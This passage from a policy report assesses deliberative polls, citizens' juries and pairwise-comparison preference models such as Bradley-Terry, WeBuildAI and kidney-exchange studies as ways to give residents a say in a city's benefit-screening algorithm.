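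Opinion on the last two proposals stayed divided. Opposition to always-on glasses rose by 18 points while support fell by only two, because far fewer people answered "don't know" or chose the middle of the scale. The forum seems mainly to have helped undecided people make up their minds, with few supporters changing sides.

Participants also tended to leave with a better opinion of AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, by about 12 points in India, Nigeria and Turkey but only one point in South Africa. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, takes the 2023 rise as evidence of the value of informed discussion. She may be partly right, but a weekend spent discussing useful features could make people like a technology more without teaching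 them much about it.

The 2023 knowledge tests partly support both readings. The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 7 to 21 percentage points. But even after the forum, only 37% of American participants could pick an accurate description of how chatbots work, and only 24% knew what kind of data developers use to train language models.

### What the companies changed

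Meta says the results of its 2023 forum guided chatbot features such as user notifications, informed its approach to chatbot memory, and helped a design team decide on a more neutral default experience (*Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, last updated in March 2026). It does not say what it would have done without the forum, so outsiders can't tell whether the forum changed these decisions or confirmed them.

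Meta cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations as long as users are aware of it, and between 74% and 84% of participants supported this. But support was higher in every country when users could also see and delete their history. Meta's summary of the finding omits this condition.

The most specific example of a product change comes from an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds. Meta says the forum played a direct role in adding "mute assist", an automatic speech-detection tool, to the options for people who build those worlds. For the later forums, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* and *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* list findings but no product changes. Stanford's announcement of the industry-wide results doesn't name a change by any of the six companies either. In it, Cohere's chief AI officer says the results underscore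 the importance of areas the company was already focusing on.

Meta had not promised any particular response to the 2023 results. Democracy Technologies noticed that some participants were confused about why Meta was consulting them and what would happen next. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, said it was fair to question the company's commitment and understandable that people wanted to see Meta use the results.

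Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* describes some changes the organisers have since made. Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results and to support independent researchers in examining the data. Stanford planned calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response. These are improvements, but Meta still decides what to do after seeing the results. On the Democracy Levels scale, the forums inform decisions (L1) and do not bind anyone.

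### Where the method is weak

Whoever writes the proposals limits what participants can refuse. Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the 2023 topics with Stanford, and none of the 36 rated proposals asked whether Meta should offer chatbots at all. Canning Malkin, a researcher on citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that public bodies similarly limit how far the discussion can go before they select any experts or participants. Meta says it picks topics that are significant, involve hard trade-offs and have several possible solutions. These criteria are reasonable for choosing design questions, but they tend to exclude the question of whether to build the system.

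The wording can also favour certain answers. Stanford's most consistent finding is that people want transparency and user control. But many proposals came in pairs, one with a safeguard and one without, and the version with the safeguard will usually look better. A preference for that version is weak evidence that safeguards would satisfy people who object to the feature itself. Romantic relationships with chatbots are an exception, since most participants did not support them even for informed users.

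None of this is inherent in deliberative polling. South Korea's 2017 poll asked whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, so participants could reject the project outright.

Averages can hide groups that moved in opposite directions. In Brazil, the average rating for human-like chatbots barely moved, from 5.64 to 5.59. But men's support rose from 59.9 to 62.7 on a 100-point scale while women's fell from 52.7 to 48.8, which nearly doubled the gap between them. In Spain, people under 25 became less willing to allow romantic relationships with chatbots, while older people became more willing. Some groups moved closer together, as people who had and hadn't used chatbots generally did.

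These subgroup results are much less certain than the national ones. The Spanish sample included only about 35 people under 25, so the margin of error on any percentage for that group is about 17 points. Small forums have the same problem. In October 2025 Stanford held a poll on Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, a subject close to the city's. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the US but only 52 from Colorado, so the margin of error for the state is about 14 points. If the city wants to know how applicants' views change, it needs to oversample applicants in both the forum and the control group.

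The small groups don't always deliberate much, either. The observer from Democracy Technologies saw good discussions in 2023, but also long silences, because speakers didn't realise they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds. Some participants kept their cameras off and said nothing despite repeated prompts. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links transcripts from Stanford forums to the opinion changes in each small group, which is a good way to check whether the discussions affected people's opinions.

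Finally, a survey taken at the end of a weekend shows little about lasting views. The 2023 design had only two surveys, and the planned calls to past participants are meant to explain the results, not to repeat the questions. In 2023, the share of US participants who saw AI's impact on their lives as positive rose from 50% to 54%. In a new US sample in 2025, it rose from 38% to 47%. Although the samples contain different people, this suggests that opinion fell between the two forums by more than either forum raised it. That change is a reason to ask again, even though Meta says the 2023 results can provide "lasting direction" for its products. The city should repeat the survey six months later, with both participants and controls.

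### Signs of a badly run forum

Someone judging a forum from its published documents should be suspicious if:

- The survey leaves out the no-build option, or the briefing gives it a weaker case than the others.
- The sponsor chose all the experts, or the organisers won't publish the briefing.
- The organisers report how many people took part but not how many they invited, or they don't compare those who came with those who stayed away.
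- There is no control group, or the organisers collected its answers but report only the participants' changes.
- The wording of a question changed between the two surveys.
- The results give support without opposition and "don't know", so that readers can't tell conversion from people making up their minds.
- The people the system would affect appear only in the overall average.
- Transcripts show that a few people did most of the talking, or that groups spent only a minute or two on the most contested proposal.

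## Running a small citizen panel

The city could use a deliberative poll to find out how many residents still oppose the benefit-screening tool after a weekend of discussion. A small citizen panel is better for learning which changes would win those residents over, or why none would, because its members have more time and must give reasons. Most well-documented panels on AI have been citizens' juries.

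### The procedure

Organisers start by inviting many more people than they need. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a national jury for which the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit recruitment agency, wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households. Only 109 eligible people volunteered, or 1.8%. The agency drew a group from these volunteers that resembled the adult population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence, and 30 people served. The organisers excluded anyone who developed AI or had a clinical job. They paid each juror A$1,015, covered travel and lent a computer to anyone who needed one.

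Advertising for jurors is easier but reaches fewer kinds of people. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of two UK juries in 2019 advertised mainly on a job website and received 451 applications for 36 places. People who never saw an advert had no chance of a place, although the Jefferson Center, which helped run the juries, describes the recruitment as "random selection".

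The city should copy a precaution the UK organisers took against filling the juries with technology enthusiasts. The organisers tried to match the jurors' answers to those from a national survey, which had asked 2,074 adults how comfortable they were with computers making more decisions without human involvement.

An oversight group, like a forum's advisory committee, then checks the materials for bias. In the UK, three people who knew the subject and had no stake in the result reviewed every scenario, witness brief, presentation and questionnaire.

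Jurors need both neutral witnesses and witnesses who argue for each side. In the UK, two neutral witnesses explained the technology and the law, and two others argued for opposite answers. In Australia, four experts recorded talks of 10 to 15 minutes, and each expert reviewed the other three's drafts. The jurors sent in questions online, and after ten days they listed what they still didn't know so that the researchers could look for evidence on it. The city should also call a caseworker and someone who has been through an investigation.

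Much of the discussion takes place in small groups. UK jurors worked in threes and sixes, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option on flip charts and marking the ones they found most important. Australian facilitators often reshuffled the groups at random so that each juror heard more people's views.

The jurors should write the recommendations themselves. In Australia, the jurors agreed on a list of topics and split into working groups of four to seven people. Each group presented its draft to the whole jury, revised it and put it to a vote. A recommendation went into the report if at least 24 jurors supported it.

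A threshold like this stops organisers from presenting a narrow majority as the jury's view, but it can also hide strong opposition. Only 28 Australian jurors attended the final meeting, so any five of them could block a proposal. A ban on AI in diagnosis would have missed the threshold even if 20 jurors had supported it. The city should therefore publish failed proposals, with the number of votes for each.

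The report should also say who disagreed with the successful proposals and why. Thirteen of the Australian jury's 15 recommendations were unanimous. One juror objected to a requirement that training data represent the whole population, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. Carter and colleagues point out that this juror wanted fairness as much as the others did but disagreed about how to achieve it. A vote count alone would have made the objection look like opposition to fairness.

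A panel takes a lot of each member's time. The UK juries lasted five days, and each juror received £500 plus £25 in expenses, a total of £18,900 for all 36. The Australian jury ran for 18 days, 15 of them online, and took at least 24 hours of each juror's time. Payments to its jurors totalled about A$30,000. Facilitators, recruitment and venues cost extra.

### The UK juries of 2019

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, commissioned two citizens' juries with a patient-safety research centre at the University of Manchester. The two organisations wanted to know whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Eighteen people met in Coventry, and another 18 met in Manchester a week later. Both juries had the same programme, materials and facilitators.

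After two days of evidence, the jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use they discussed the same three imaginary systems and then voted anonymously. The last four columns show each system's share of the 36 votes.

| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
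|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Full | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| B | 85% | Partial | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| C | 95% | None | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

In the two health scenarios, jurors cared most about saving lives and not wasting organs, and thought explanations could wait. One juror said of the kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best person for a job and wanted rejected candidates to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and thought an explanation could help an officer and an offender talk about the decision. Some jurors countered that police officers and recruiters are biased too, and that an accurate system might correct for that bias.

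On the fifth day the jurors answered general questions. None of them wanted an explanation in every context, and only one thought an AI system should explain a decision that a human normally wouldn't.

Benefit screening resembles the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios more than the stroke scenario. An applicant who learns that the tool flagged a large deposit can show that the money was a loan from her sister. The city therefore shouldn't treat the votes on health care as evidence that residents would accept an unexplained fraud score.

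Even the health votes are weak evidence of whether jurors would give up two or three points of accuracy for an explanation, because system A makes 25 mistakes in every 100 decisions and system C makes five. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) acknowledges that some experts consider the choice between accuracy and explanation a false dichotomy, because developers can find ways to explain highly accurate systems. It also accepts that the juries may have heard too much about accuracy and too little about how robust the systems would be.

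The choice of witnesses may also have contributed to the difference between the scenarios. For the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke patients. For the other two, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Van der Veer and colleagues list this as a limitation, yet they also suggest that a general legal right to explanations may not be in people's best interests. The choices of 36 people between three imaginary systems are weak evidence for that conclusion. In their guidance, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute more cautiously advise organisations to consider the context when explaining AI decisions.

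**Two juries can hear the same evidence and disagree.** On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly, with six votes for each system. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, three chose C and one chose A. If the ICO had held only one jury, it would have concluded either that the public was divided or that it clearly preferred a compromise, depending on the city.

Chance could explain some of the gap. Randomly splitting the 36 votes on recruitment into two groups of 18 would produce a difference of eight or more votes for system B about 2% of the time. That is unlikely but not extraordinary, since a gap could have appeared in any of four scenarios. Jurors also influence each other, so one persuasive person in Coventry may have moved several votes. The result is therefore closer to two observations, one from each jury, than to 36 independent ones.

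On the other three scenarios, the two juries voted similarly, which makes those results more credible. The city could get the same check by running two panels of 15 to 18 people instead of one of 30 to 36. Payments to jurors would be about the same, but facilitators would have to spend more time.

**Jurors could not reject all three systems.** All were automated, and there was no option to leave the decision to a doctor, recruiter or police officer. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors had said they were not very or not at all comfortable with more decisions being fully automatic. The organisers had taken care to recruit people with this view.

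Some jurors who voted for system A may have wanted a human to decide and chosen A as the closest option, though the vote can't show how many. In the criminal justice discussions, jurors doubted that AI was suited to such a complicated task without human involvement. One group listed more contact with police officers as an advantage of A, and said that officers would take remorse into account.

The oversight panel was unlikely to catch this problem, because its job was to look for bias towards accuracy or explanation, and both positions assumed there would be an automated system. An oversight group should therefore also ask which answers the ballot leaves out.

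### The Australian jury of 2023

The Australian organisers asked under what circumstances, "if any", the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so the jurors could answer "none". They set conditions instead. Their main recommendation was a national charter for AI in healthcare, managed by an independent body whose chair has no ties to the health system or investors.

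The jurors also recommended that an AI system be approved only if it performs at least as well as current practice and its developer discloses its training data, flaws and limitations. Once it was in use, hospitals would have to report bad outcomes and misuse, and evaluators would keep checking that the benefits outweighed the harms. Patients would be able to refuse AI or ask about alternatives. The jurors wanted health workers to be trained before they use a system, and they wanted a public education programme and, where possible, open-source software.

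These conditions are more useful to a regulator than a simple yes, because a particular product can fail them. The jurors also called access to AI in healthcare a universal right of all Australians, so they were not just looking for reasons to refuse it.

The jurors studied screening and diagnosis, with four case studies, but many of their recommendations went beyond that question to cover all AI in healthcare. Carter and colleagues accept that different case studies might have led to different judgements. No one had to act on the recommendations. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial on the jury, argues that the jury's real value depends on timely and systematic implementation.

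### Evaluating a panel

In 2021 the OECD published criteria for evaluating deliberative processes, but little practical advice on how to apply them. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) turns them into a checklist for citizens' juries called C-JuRI (Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement). The checklist has 14 criteria, divided into 77 items. Evaluators judge each item using juror questionnaires, transcripts of the discussions, or planning documents. Frost and colleagues tried it on the Australian jury.

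| Criterion | What a good jury needs | Findings for the Australian jury |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable purpose | A real policy question and a clear use for the answer | Clear aims, but few policymakers involved, and nearly a third of jurors wanted more time |
| Unbiased framing | A clear question that doesn't steer jurors | Jurors found it clear, but nobody asked them whether it was biased |
| Involvement in the design | Comments from experts and stakeholders with different views | Many kinds of expert, but only one on policy |
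| Transparency | Public information on aims, funding, rules and who shaped the process | A public website, but without the names of the expert advisers |
| Representativeness | An equal chance of selection, a balanced group and help with costs | A lottery, pay and travel, but no money for childcare |
| Neutral facilitation | Facilitators who draw out quiet people and keep their own views private | Jurors felt that everyone was polite and respectful |
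| Online tools | Tools that everyone can use and outsiders can check | Good technical support, but eight jurors did not find the message boards an easy way to communicate |
| Evidence | Accurate, varied and balanced material from a known source | Credible witnesses, but jurors didn't know who had chosen the evidence |
| Quality of judgement | Jurors who give reasons and weigh trade-offs | The transcripts contain examples of both |
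| Knowledge gains | Jurors who understand the issue and each other better | The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86% |
| Chance to speak | Equal opportunities to influence the discussion | Three jurors did not think opportunities were equal |
| Respect | Jurors who listen and feel heard | All felt that the group respected their opinions |
| Free decisions | Jurors who control the wording and can publish a minority report | They could do both, though two were unsure how they were meant to reach a decision |
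| Privacy | Protection from exposure and outside pressure | Rules were in place, but nobody asked jurors whether they had worked |

Frost and colleagues found evidence that the jury met 67 of the 77 items, though they saw room for improvement on 11 of these. Six items were questions they thought of too late to ask the jurors, and one did not apply. The jury failed the remaining three, which all concern disclosure. The organisers did not publish the names of everyone who had influenced the design, tell jurors who had chosen the evidence, or publish those people's conflicts of interest. Opponents in a dispute over a welfare algorithm would probably ask about these things first.

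The score of 67 is probably too high. Three of the four people who judged the evidence had helped to run the jury. For many items they needed only one or two good examples, and in more than 30 hours of recordings some juror will almost always give a reason or weigh a trade-off. After hearing complaints that some jurors spoke more than others, they changed the questionnaire to ask whether everyone had opportunities to speak, rather than equal opportunities. They reasoned that people will never all speak for the same length of time, but the new wording will make it harder to notice when a few people dominate.

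C-JuRI is still a good list of what to record, and the city should read it before its panel starts, because nobody can ask the jurors a missed question afterwards. Frost and colleagues suggest having an independent evaluator observe the discussions as they happen, which would also keep organisers from evaluating their own work.

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for a public say over data, organised the UK's People's Panel on AI in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. According to its *People's Panel on AI* (2023), the plan was for 12 randomly selected people to attend public events around the summit, discuss them and give a verdict. Its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes a day when members heard talks on the future of work, watched recordings from the summit's closing session and questioned experts. The panel had an independent evaluation.

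In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, Davies (2023) expected the evaluation to be complete in late November and planned to use it in the final write-up. The claims about the panel's influence come from people close to it. Connected by Data (2024) reports that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions four months later, based on an event where the speakers were panel members, organisers and advisers. An outside evaluator could check this claim by asking officials which decisions they would have made differently without the panel.

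### How the remit limits the answer

The People's Panel could discuss any use of AI. Its members wanted to ban profiling that undermines equality and did not want AI to replace judges or jurors. The 2019 juries had no way to record such refusals when they voted on the criminal justice scenario. But a panel with this wide a remit produces general principles, so the city would not learn whether its own tool amounts to unacceptable profiling.

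Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, asked a jury of Brussels residents how an AI system should share out electricity during a shortage, and therefore which households would go without. They had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this at all, because the jury was part of a research project about AI. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

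The researchers now agree with the complaint. They write that by imposing the restriction they risked using the jurors' voices for aims the project had already fixed, and that people affected by a problem should help define it. They also criticize their choice of experts, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, because members of local energy-sharing groups could have spoken from experience.

The system existed only as an idea, so nobody could answer the jurors' detailed questions about its data or how it would reach decisions. The jury produced seven principles, such as solidarity, privacy and transparency. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that these resemble the abstract lists that experts write without consulting anyone. A city that holds its panel early can partly make up for the missing detail by bringing past files and error rates from similar systems elsewhere.

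The Brussels jury also shrank. The organisers picked 20 people from about 100 volunteers, but 14 came to the first eight-hour session, 12 to the second and nine to the last, even though the sessions were at weekends and the jurors were paid. People who dislike a project may be especially likely to leave when they find they can't say so. Organisers should therefore report how many people finished, ask those who left why, and compare their initial opinions with those of the people who stayed.

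### What about 30 people can show

A panel of 30 people is a poor way to estimate percentages. Even if the panel were a random sample, the margin of error on an evenly split vote would be about 18 percentage points. Real panels are not random samples, because they consist of the few people who accept an invitation. Brussels jurors often said they had joined because they were already interested in AI or civic life.

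A random panel of 30 has a 29% chance of including no applicants, so even a unanimous panel could support a tool that every applicant opposes. The city could give applicants extra seats or their own panel. It could also consult a standing body like Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents people on benefits.

A larger panel would reduce these problems but create others. Carter and colleagues warn that in bigger groups, blocs can form and some people stay quiet because they assume others will speak for them. They consider 20 to 50 people typical.

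A small panel can find objections and test them. An objection from one juror shows that at least one resident holds it, and several days of questioning show whether it rests on a mistake, whether a design change would resolve it, and whether others come to share it. Jurors can also write conditions that officials had not considered. The panel does not need to represent the city accurately to do any of this, though a more varied panel will find more objections.

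Agreement between separate panels is better evidence of what the wider public would think. *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes an Irish jury of 24 people that spent 12 weeks on the subject in 2024. Like the Australian jury, the Irish jury asked for an independent authority, in this case a regulator, according to Silicon Republic's *Citizens’ jury wants an AI healthcare regulator in Ireland* (2025). Carter and colleagues found similar demands for oversight and independent evaluation in two earlier UK panels, a 29-person jury on automated decisions and a 50-person council on biometrics.

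Informed people in these countries, then, quite likely want someone independent to check AI systems. But people who like a system and people who distrust it can easily agree on this. The city would learn more by asking its panel what the independent checker should do if the tool wrongly flags one applicant in ten, and whether any error rate would be low enough.

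## Learning each person's priorities from their choices

A citizen panel could recommend that caseworkers start with applications that show large unexplained deposits, but it can't compare the thousands of files that reach the benefits office. Computational social choice can apply residents' judgements to every file. Each resident looks at pairs of imaginary applications and chooses which one in each pair deserves a closer look. Software uses these choices to estimate that person's priorities and predict what they would choose in new cases.

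### From choices to weights

The usual way to analyse pairwise comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the version most studies of AI use, each person scores a case by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. The further apart two scores are, the more predictable the choice:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F × (A_F − B_F)

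A_F and B_F are the values of feature F in the two cases, and β_F is the weight this person gives to that feature. The left side is the log-odds of choosing A over B, which is zero when both choices are equally likely. Software searches for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

Suppose one resident's answers produce the weights below. Her weight for children is negative because she would rather spare families an investigation.

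| Feature | Weight | Application A | Application B | Difference | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained deposits (hundreds of euros) | 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Missing documents | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Children in the household | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

The last column adds up to 0.9, so the odds that she picks A are e^0.9, or about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%. If A had three children instead of one, the sum would be −0.1 and the probability would be 48%.

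The ratio of two weights shows how she trades one feature against another. For her, a missing document counts as much as €150 of unexplained deposits. The overall size of the weights shows how consistently she applies her priorities. If every weight doubled, she would make the same trade-offs, but her probability of choosing A in the original pair would rise from 71% to 86%. A large weight can mean that someone answers consistently, so it doesn't show that they feel strongly.

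### Self-driving cars and kidneys

The Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars with failed brakes, has the largest collection of such choices, but only a few from each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues had about 14 comparisons per voter in 2017, which they accept may be too few for accurate individual models. They got more accurate predictions by linking the models, so that everyone's answers helped to estimate each person's weights. But linking probably also makes people with unusual priorities look more typical than they are, which would be a serious drawback for a city that wants to find minority objections.

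Matching patients and donors in a kidney exchange is closer to a decision that a public body might automate. A patient whose willing donor is incompatible can swap donors with another patient in the same position, and algorithms work out the swaps. There are often several ways to match the largest possible number of patients, so the algorithm needs a way to break ties. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's choices to break these ties.

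The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics of a patient should count and which should not. People most often named age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. They named age 80 times as something that should count, but the instructions had given it as an example, which probably inflated the number.

The researchers then gave each characteristic two values, such as 30 or 70 years old, which made eight imaginary patients and 28 pairs. In experiments that ended in 2017, 289 participants judged all 28 pairs. They chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness in 94% of the comparisons that included this patient. The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission was chosen in only 6%.

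Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers. The favourite patient received a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.24, so the model predicts that a random participant would choose the favourite over the runner-up 81% of the time (1 / 1.24). They warn that these scores don't mean saving the favourite is four times as important. In their simulations, evenly spaced weights in the same order led to almost the same transplants, because the algorithm used the weights only to break ties. The city couldn't assume that the exact scores matter so little if it used them to set a cut-off for investigations.

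The tie-breaking rule had a large effect on some patients, although about 62% of pairs found a match with or without it. Under the rule, the most favoured kind of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured kind. The rule mostly affected people with hard-to-match blood types, who have few other chances of a match. The city should run a similar simulation before it adopts any weights, to see which applicants the weights would affect most.

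Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants were online workers who earned a dollar for a survey that took seven minutes on average, and they had no expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A real exchange would also need to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

### WeBuildAI

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, and people who had a stake in how it distributed food. Shops and caterers tell the non-profit when they have surplus food, a dispatcher chooses an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer delivers it. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The non-profit wanted an algorithm that would reduce the dispatchers' workload and spread the food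 more fairly. The main trade-off was between sending food where the need was greatest and keeping volunteers' drives short.

The 23 participants came from four groups: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. Over a year, they went through these steps:

1. The researchers took eight factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the number of weeks since the last donation. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at clients' race, gender or age.
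2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients while thinking aloud. Software learned the participant's weights using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Participants who wanted to go further wrote a scoring rule of their own, with points for each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the learned model.
4. Participants answered 50 new comparisons, and the researchers tested both models on them. They showed each participant the two models without saying which was which, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then chose one.
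5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, combined these lists, and a dispatcher would choose from the top 12.

Of the 15 participants who completed all the individual sessions, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. *WeBuildAI* gives accuracy figures for 14 of them. On average, the learned models correctly predicted 83% of the new answers and the handwritten rules 78%, but accuracy varied widely between participants. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, while her own rule was right 80% of the time.

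Some participants chose between their own rule and the learned model for reasons other than accuracy. One director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. Four others chose their own rules mainly because these weighed the factors better. Some learned models contained priorities that participants rejected, such as a steady preference for larger organisations. If the researchers had kept the more accurate model for each person, several people would have been represented by a model they disagreed with.

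Making the models also changed people's views. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing her rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, and she used the next set of comparisons to check whether she could stick to that.

All but one participant thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the non-profit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 votes out of 100. Participants favoured the staff because they thought staff knew the whole operation, but by the same reasoning the city's benefits office would have the largest say over its own tool.

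In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants also said they trusted the result and found it fair, but they were volunteers who had spent up to a year helping to build the algorithm.

The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them and that the non-profit had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. The city's equivalent would be asking caseworkers to speak for applicants, which would be harder to justify because the city has the applicants' addresses.

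### Whether people give the same answers twice

All these models assume that people's priorities stay the same long enough to measure. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, individuals almost never changed their answers. On three controversial pairs of patients, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs.

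Carelessness doesn't explain this inconsistency well. When asked to confirm each choice, participants went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They were most inconsistent when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as in the example of the applicant with three children.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each day's answers. Two weighted-sum models of the same person from different days agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, on average. Models of two different people agreed on 78%, so a city that asks everyone only once could mistake some of the day-to-day variation in each person's answers for disagreement between residents. The true gap between people is probably somewhat larger, because the models used to compare different people were trained on answers from all the sessions. Some of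 the apparent change within a person comes from training each model on only one day's answers. When the researchers simulated someone who always followed the same rule, the daily models agreed on only 89% of pairs.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session contained 60 comparisons between kidney patients described by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

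On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. The 20% rate is more serious than it looks, because the less common answer can't exceed 50%, and even someone who tossed a coin for each of the six to ten showings would depart from their usual answer only about 34% to 38% of the time.

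The 404 people may also be more consistent than most. Another 823 passed the attention checks but did not complete enough sessions, and people who return several times for a survey are probably more conscientious than those who drop out.

**Keswani and colleagues distinguish moral change from noise.** Moral change is a revision the person has reasons for, such as deciding after some thought that a patient's criminal record shouldn't matter. A system meant to reflect people's values should follow it. Noise comes from things with no moral significance, such as tiredness or distraction, and the system should ignore it.

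It is often impossible to tell from the choices alone why a participant's priorities seemed to change. Many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Their later answers are the better guide if they had worked out what they cared about, but their earlier answers are better if they were tired and taking a shortcut. Other participants kept using many features and changed how much each one counted. They may have been thinking carefully about each case, or they may not yet have had a settled view.

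Models built with one common method had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable ones. A city that relies on these models would therefore tend to represent residents who find the choices difficult much less accurately than others. The study covered only days, and its participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so it can't show how much a caseworker's priorities would change over a year of using a real tool.

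### What the models leave out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans to find out how people reach these decisions. The interviewees discussed which features of a kidney patient should matter, then talked through three pairwise comparisons.

Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't represent. For example, some cared whether a patient had children but not how many. Others thought time on the waiting list became important only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. The importance of some features also depended on other features. Two people, for instance, counted dependents only if the dependents or the patient were young. In a weighted sum, each extra child or year counts the same, regardless of the patient's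 other features.

People also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering, and others thought whoever had waited longest had the fairest claim. A model of each person's choices would give waiting time a positive weight in every case, so it would hide these differences, as the city's three-option questionnaire did.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements or said that more information might change them. One participant said he chose patient A because ten more years would let a parent see a child grow up, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". A survey would have recorded only his vote for patient A. However, 20 interviews are too few to show how common each way of reasoning is, and people's explanations may not match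 how they decide.

Simple models can predict people's choices well. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees on the food-rescue data, but a linear model was the most accurate. That accuracy is a good reason to use a simple model when the city only wants to sort routine files. It is a weaker reason for unusual files, where thresholds and exceptions matter most and random test pairs provide little evidence. A public body also has to explain its decisions, and a correct prediction made for the wrong reason won't help an applicant who appeals.

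### Practical checks

The city can find many of these problems by changing how it runs the survey. It should repeat some questions, both within a session and on another day. Six repeated pairs in a set of 60 wouldn't make a session too long, since sessions in the larger kidney study took about 22 minutes. The city should repeat both easy and hard pairs, swapping the two applications and reordering their features so that people don't recognise the repeats.

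Repeated questions also show how accurate a model can be. If a resident gives her usual answer to a hard pair 80% of the time, no model can predict her answers to that pair with more than 80% accuracy. That accuracy may therefore be the best possible on hard pairs, but it would be poor on easy ones.

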